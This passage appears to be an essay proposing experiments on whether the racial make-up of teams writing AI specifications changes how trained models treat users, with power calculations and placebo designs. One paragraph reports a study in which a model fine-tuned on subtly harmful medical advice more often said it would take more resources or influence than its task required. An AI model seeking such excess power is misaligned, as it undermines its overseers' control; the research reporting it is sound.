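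Selection may explain why the women in the experiment on predicting mathematics scores wrote programs as biased as the men's, since women who choose a machine-learning course already differ from most women. In Chicago, Black and white officers still behaved differently after years in the same department, so a shared employer doesn't always make people alike. Drafting a specification may fall between these two cases. It leaves more room for values than predicting a test score does, but colleagues review a drafter's work much more closely than anyone watches an officer on patrol.

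Staff may also see a problem and be unable to do anything about it. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 people who worked in software. Among those who saw ethical problems in their employer's products, about a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene. Commercial pressure was one reason. Of the 22 people who said their company put deadlines first, 14 said this got in the way of ethics, as did 14 of the 25 who said their company put investors first.

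In one survey, women were more likely than men to say that their employer valued their opinions on ethical issues, and Black respondents were more likely to say so than white respondents. This is evidence against the idea that companies silence minority staff. But the two largest groups in the survey were white men from rich countries and Black women from poorer ones, so the differences may be due to where people worked. The survey also covered software in general, not just AI, and measured only respondents' beliefs about their own influence.

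### Why the effect could be larger than in a bureaucracy

The same specification applies to every user, whereas an official deals with a small share of the public. In Chicago, Black police officers made 29 percent fewer stops than white officers. At that rate, a force of 1,000 white officers that replaced one of them with a Black officer would make about 0.03 percent fewer stops. A new drafter would change the same share of an AI's answers by altering three in every 10,000, and a single clause on a common subject could alter many more.

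Every copy of a model has had the same training, so a user also can't hope for a more lenient copy next time. Automating Dutch traffic fines had a similar effect. Before 1990, a driver who could prove that a speed sign was missing might persuade a prosecutor to lower the fine. Bovens and Zouridis report that under the automated system the law no longer allowed such reductions.

Courts develop their rules one case at a time, and later judges can correct earlier ones. In their paper on discretion, Buyl and colleagues point out that a choice made in training can repeat across millions of conversations as soon as a company releases the model. A company that finds a fault in that choice can also correct it for everyone at once, but a drafting team whose members are alike might not notice the fault.

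Drafters at a company may also face weaker outside checks than the Dutch designers did. The designers were translating a law that parliament had passed, and a court could rule that they had got it wrong. The Living Library's *Of the People, by the Algorithm* lists explicit democratic authorisation of a system's objectives as one condition for AI to strengthen political representation. A company's specification has no such authorisation, so its drafters' own views could matter more.

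### Why it could be smaller

A police officer's decision takes effect immediately, while a drafter's sentence has to get through several stages. Colleagues review it, and lawyers or managers may object. A law may already settle the question, as Chinese law does for some political subjects. The company may drop the sentence if it would drive customers away. Training then has to change a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of other people's writing. For example, the lean toward white annotators was already present in models that had never had preference training.

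The model also interprets whatever the drafters leave unspecified, as Claude does with the guidance in its constitution to be ethical. In Kozachek and Srivastava's experiment, results differed more between models than between instructions.

Losses at each stage multiply. Suppose that two teams of ten would want different answers to 20 percent of requests, that review removes half of those differences, and that training passes on a tenth of what remains. The finished models would then differ in

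0.20 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.01

or 1 percent of their answers. These numbers are invented, but they show how the arguments for a larger and a smaller effect can both be right. Replacing all 1,000 white officers in the imaginary police force would cut stops by 29 percent, so replacing the whole drafting team has a far smaller effect on the average decision. But the drafting team has only ten people. Each new drafter changes about 0.1 percent of answers, roughly three times the share of stops that each new officer changes.

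The 1 percent would not be spread evenly, because drafters have more influence on subjects where the law allows several answers, the company has no strong commercial interest, and people's experiences lead them to disagree. One such subject is how much benefit of the doubt to give a man who complains about the police. So two teams' models might seem identical in a general test and still give him noticeably different advice.

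## How to test the effect of a drafting team

No one has published an experiment that trains a model on each of many teams' specifications and compares how the models treat people. Huang and colleagues came closest, but they used only one text from the public and one from Anthropic. A better experiment would need dozens of teams, but it could be done without a large AI company, because small open models are fairly cheap to train and a few people can write a short set of rules in a day.

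### Forming the teams

Suppose researchers want to know whether Black and white Americans would write rules that make a model treat people differently. They could recruit 138 people from each group and form 69 teams of four: 23 all Black, 23 all white, and 23 with two members from each group. A computer would randomly assign each person to a team.

Letting people choose their teammates would spoil the comparison. Düker and Rieber (2024), in *Performance, Knowledge Acquisition and Satisfaction in Self-selected Groups*, found that in a compulsory university course, groups that students chose themselves did worse on joint assignments than randomly assigned groups. The gap hardly changed when they controlled for members' skill, sex and home region. A researcher comparing existing teams therefore could not rely on such controls to remove the effect of how the teams formed.

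If people are randomly assigned to mixed or uniform teams, comparing those teams is a true experiment. A comparison of all-Black and all-white teams is weaker because race isn't randomly assigned, so the teams may also differ in age, education or region. A trait that the researchers overlook could create a false effect, as birth weight did in the Florida study.

Researchers can reduce this risk by recruiting people of similar age and education for both groups. They can also randomly allocate people to teams and accept only allocations that give teams the right composition and balance their other traits, as in *Inspection-Guided Randomization* (2024). But if a company that hired more Black drafters would also get people from different regions, balancing the teams by region would remove part of what the company would gain.

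### Writing the rules

Every team would get the same brief, time limit and maximum length. The brief would list about twenty situations people disagree about, such as a man complaining about a police search or a shopkeeper wondering whether to call the police about some teenagers. The teams would write general rules for a model to follow in them, without seeing the test prompts. They would also have to work without AI, because teams that asked the same model for help would probably get the same suggestions.

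Contested situations matter because a capable model can handle easy ones with little guidance. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) compared 339 constitutions by giving each one to the same Gemini model, which judged whether instructions to a robot were acceptable. The model agreed with human judgements 85.1 percent of the time with Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, 85.6 percent with the Hippocratic Oath, and 86.4 percent with nine principles from Anthropic. These texts, written by a novelist, a doctor and an AI company, were very different, but the model's own common sense made up for most of the differences.

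When the researchers told the model to treat good as bad but still obey its constitution, the same three texts gave 65.1, 58.1 and 69.8 percent. The differences between the texts mattered much more once the model's common sense no longer helped. Inverting the model's values would be undesirable in the drafting experiment, but situations in which common sense doesn't settle the answer should have a similar effect.

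### From text to model

The easiest way to apply a team's specification is to give it to a model as instructions at the start of each conversation. The researchers would use the same model for every team's specification, so they would learn within a day or so how much difference the wording can make.

Training takes longer but is closer to what companies do. *Open Character Training* (2025) provides an open recipe and uses it to train three small models on constitutions for 11 characters. The recipe first creates pairs of better and worse answers for preference training, then trains the model on what it writes about its own character. The drafting experiment would use the same prompts and settings for every team and change only the text. It should also include a few models trained without any team's text, because training itself can change how a model treats people.

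Researchers should test the models only after all training has finished, because a difference that later training removes would never reach users. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compared two copies of a model, one trained on stories about well-behaved AIs and the other on stories about badly behaved ones. After later training in reasoning, the two copies scored about the same on most realistic tests. The effects of stories may fade more easily than those of rules.

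Researchers should also test each model with its reasoning switched on and off. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and then asked whether it would take more resources or influence than its task required. With reasoning on, it answered almost exactly like a copy trained only on good advice. With reasoning off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often than that copy did.

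### What to measure

The main measure would be the share of paired prompts on which a model treats two people differently without good reason. Researchers could decide what counts as a good reason using the labels in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026). A pair is "invariant" if both people should get the same answer, "dependent" if the answer must account for the difference between them, and "agnostic" if either is acceptable. A question about a complaint deadline would be invariant for a Black man and a white man, while a question about cancer screening may be dependent for a man and a woman. Only invariant pairs would count toward the measure, and people from both groups should agree on the labels before any team starts writing.

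Unequal treatment can take several forms:

| Measure | By who is asking | By who is being discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model helps one user and turns another away | It will criticise one group but not another |
| Quality | One user gets more complete advice | It judges the same conduct more harshly in one person |
| Tone | It is warmer or more hesitant with one user | It describes one person with more suspicion |
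| Accuracy | One user gets more factual errors | It gets more facts wrong about one group |

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) was an early large study of whether a chatbot's answers depend on who is asking. The company had ChatGPT answer the same requests from users with different names, and had GPT-4o compare the answers. Quality did not vary with the sex or race a name suggested. Names led to a harmful stereotype in about 0.1 percent of cases overall, and in up to about 1 percent in some domains with older models. GPT-4o agreed with human raters more than 90 percent of the time about sex stereotypes, but less often about racial ones.

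An outcome that rare would be a poor main measure for the drafting experiment, because a thousand pairs of prompts would produce only about one stereotype. Refusals may be just as uninformative. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) asked for career advice as eight kinds of person and got no refusals. The answers were about equally long, but their tone differed. Accuracy can also vary with the user. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), models answered some sets of factual questions less accurately when users described themselves as sceptical or credulous.

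Differences in how models treat the people being discussed are often easier to find. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), 18 models assessed call-centre workers from transcripts, and changing a sign of identity changed the verdict in 5 to 13 percent of cases. Another test is to have a model argue each side of the same political issue. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were even-handed about 90 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for Grok 4.3. *Clash of Languages* (2026) subtracts the hedging score for one side from the score for the other, so a model that adds caveats to everything doesn't look biased.

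Some of these differences are random. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) compared how often decisions changed when a patient's name changed with a noise floor, which measures how often they change by chance. One model changed its decision about strong opioids in 8.6 percent of cases when the name changed, but its noise floor was 16 percent. The choice of name also mattered. Another model rated the pain of patients from other groups an average of 0.13 points higher than that of a white man called Greg Baker, but only 0.01 points higher than that of one called Todd Walsh. The drafting experiment should therefore use many names for each group and ask each question more than once.

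The test also has to include ordinary written answers. Demir and colleagues tried a training method that made a model's multiple-choice answers more consistent but did much less to make its prose consistent. They had three AI models grade whether the prose kept the same substance, tone and assumptions about the person's ability, and whether it included needless remarks about identity. Graders in the drafting experiment should not know which team's text a model learned from. Some graders should be people, drawn from both groups, in case AI graders prefer one group's style.

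### How many teams

Suppose that a typical model treats people differently without good reason on 10 percent of pairs, and that the researchers want to detect a difference of 2 percentage points between all-Black and all-white teams. *Changing cluster composition in cluster randomised controlled trials* gives a standard formula for experiments with two arms. With arms of equal size, it becomes

teams per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / D²

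where D is the difference to detect and V is the variance of the teams' scores within an arm. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size D.

V has three parts. Teams with the same make-up will write different rules, and a standard deviation of 2 points between them would give a variance of 4. Two models trained on the same text will also differ, which might add 1. Finally, a limited number of prompts measures each model imperfectly. With 1,125 pairs, this adds about 10 × 90 / 1,125 = 0.8. The total is 5.8, so the experiment needs

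2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5.8 / 4 ≈ 23 teams per arm

To detect a difference of 1 point, it would need about 91. More prompts or more training would help only a little:

| Design | V | Teams per arm for 2 points | Teams per arm for 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,125 pairs, one training run per text | 5.8 | 23 | 91 |
| Ten times as many pairs | 5.08 | 20 | 80 |
| Ten training runs per text | 4.9 | 20 | 77 |
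| Unlimited pairs and runs | 4.0 | 16 | 63 |

Even with perfect measurement, each team would have written only one text. Researchers who randomise whole classrooms have the same problem. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* advises that the number of classrooms usually matters more than the number of pupils in each.

If an experiment has only one team per arm, adding prompts can make false positives more common. Suppose the make-up of teams has no effect. The difference between the two models will still have a standard deviation of √(2 × 5.8), or 3.4 points. A researcher who treats the prompts as the only source of error will calculate a standard error of √(2 × 0.8), or about 1.3 points, and call any difference above 2.5 points significant. That will happen 47 percent of the time. With ten times as many prompts, the calculated standard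 error falls to 0.4 points and the false positive rate rises to 81 percent.

For example, in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained the same speech recognition system several times with different random seeds and measured how its errors differed between groups of speakers. Expanding one test of accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made the confidence interval for a single run nine times narrower, but the spread between runs hardly changed. The usual checks would not have revealed this spread, because all the runs were almost equally accurate on recordings like those in their training data.

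The variances of 4 and 1 are guesses, and the 1, for differences between training runs, may be too low. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a standard deviation between training runs of about 4.4 points, a variance of 19. If the drafting experiment's models varied that much, it would need 95 teams per arm, or 27 if the researchers averaged ten training runs for each text. The prompts may also be noisier than assumed. If the 1,125 pairs are 225 situations with five pairs of names each, the answers within a situation will be related. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

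A pilot should therefore come first, with perhaps ten teams of the same make-up and several models trained on each text. Very small experiments can't replace the full one. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that an exact test with three runs per arm can't give a p-value below 0.10. There are only 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and 2 of them separate the arms perfectly, so a perfect separation would occur by chance 2 times in 20.

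### Separating the mechanisms

The mixed teams show whether members influence one another. If these teams only compromise between their members' views, their models should score halfway between those of the all-Black and all-white teams. If their models score well below both, the members may have caught problems that the other teams missed.

To find out whether the benefit of a mixed team comes from discussion, researchers could have other people write rules alone. An editor who doesn't know the writers would combine four of these drafts by a fixed procedure. The result would contain what four people knew but nothing they might have learned from one another, so comparing it with a mixed team's work would directly measure how much team members influence each other. Researchers could also give all-white teams a written briefing by Black contributors. If these teams did as well as mixed teams,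 the benefit would come mainly from knowledge.

Researchers can use the same texts to test the effect of company review. A panel of lawyers, product managers and policy staff would revise each text without knowing who wrote it, and the researchers would train a second model on the revised version. Comparing the two models for each text would cancel out most of the variation between teams. If review changed every text in an arm by about the same amount, 15 teams per arm would be enough to detect whether it had narrowed the gap between the arms by 2 points. The results would also replace the invented figure that review removes half of the differences between teams.

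Researchers could test symbolic effects without writing any new texts. They would let a few thousand people use the same model and tell half of them, truthfully, who had written its rules. They could then compare how much the two groups trusted the model, how much they told it about their circumstances, and how often they noticed a planted error. Since the model would be the same for both groups, any difference would come from knowing who wrote the rules.

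With this many arms and measures, some differences may appear by chance. For eight independent comparisons at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 percent. The researchers should name one main comparison in advance and correct the rest for multiple testing. Software such as *evalci* (2026) applies this correction across every comparison, not only the reported ones. The researchers should also be careful about testing whether one effect depends on another, such as whether discussion matters more in mixed teams, because detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes about four times as many teams.

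### A placebo for rater pools

A study of raters can use a simpler check. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, models trained on white raters' ratings were slightly more emotionally aware than models trained on Black raters' ratings. To test whether race contributed to the difference, researchers could shuffle the labels "Black" and "white" among the raters and train a new pair of models on the resulting groups' ratings.

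Suppose they do this 19 times. If race makes no difference, the real pair is one of 20 arbitrary pairs, and it has a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest gap. A real gap larger than all 19 placebo gaps would therefore be significant at the 5 percent level. The shuffled groups would be as small as the real ones and would also have rated partly different answers, so the test allows for both weaknesses in the original experiment.

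When researchers shuffle the group labels, they must keep each rater's ratings together. If they shuffled individual ratings, every group would contain a mix of everyone's ratings, and the gaps between placebo groups would be too small. They could also shuffle labels only among equally strict raters, so that the placebo groups differ in strictness as much as the real groups do. If the placebo groups' models then differed as much as the real groups' models, strictness would be enough to explain the original result.

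*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) used a similar control when it trained a model to be politically even-handed. One version was trained on articles correctly labeled with their editorial perspective, and another on the same articles with the labels shuffled. A placebo test for the drafting experiment could use the existing models. The researchers would only need to shuffle which teams counted as all-Black and all-white, recalculate the gap, and repeat this a few thousand times.

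### Following red teams' findings

To test the effect of a red team's make-up, researchers would have to track each failure the team finds until someone fixes it. Several teams of each make-up would probe the same model for the same number of hours, and the same annotators would judge all the conversations. The overlap between the failures that different teams found would give a rough estimate of how many failures all the teams missed.

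They would then train a copy of the model on each team's findings, with the same number of fixes for every team, and test all the copies on new requests from people in both groups. If the copies improved equally, the differences between the teams' findings would have had little effect on users. A company could learn something similar during its normal work by randomly choosing half of its less serious findings to fix in the first round and leaving the rest for the second. If the problems in both halves became rarer after the first round, general training probably caused the improvement.

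The last test should come after any further preference training, because that training could undo a fix even if nobody changed the rule behind it. Demir and colleagues found that ordinary preference training improved a small model's answers overall but made it treat people less consistently. One reason was that the program that scored its answers gave the same text a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man.

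### Results for and against an effect

The best evidence for an effect would be a gap of at least 2 points between all-Black and all-white teams. The gap should appear in more than one base model, both when models are trained on the specification and when they are given it as instructions. It should also be larger on contested subjects than on recipes or travel plans, where the drafters' backgrounds shouldn't matter. A gap of the same size on recipes would suggest that one group's teams had written clearer or more cautious rules.

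A nonsignificant result alone would not count against an effect. With 23 teams per arm and the assumed variances, the standard error of the gap is about 0.7 points. If the measured gap were zero, its 90 percent confidence interval would run from about −1.2 to 1.2 points. Kaplan recommends reporting this range because it shows how large an effect the experiment could have missed. In this case, the researchers could reject an effect of 2 points but not one of 1 point.

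The gap might also appear when the model gets the texts as instructions but disappear after the model is trained on them. That would mean different authors had written rules different enough to change the model's behavior, but training did not preserve the difference. A company with a better training method might get a different result, so this would be evidence more about training than about authors.

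Perhaps the most likely outcome is that individual teams differ a good deal, but groups of teams with different racial make-ups don't. If the variance between teams is 4, two teams with the same make-up will produce models that differ by about 2.3 points on average, apart from any noise in training or testing. Who wrote the specification would then matter, but nobody could predict how from the writers' race. In that case, a company would gain more from commissioning and testing several independent drafts than from changing the make-up of a single team.
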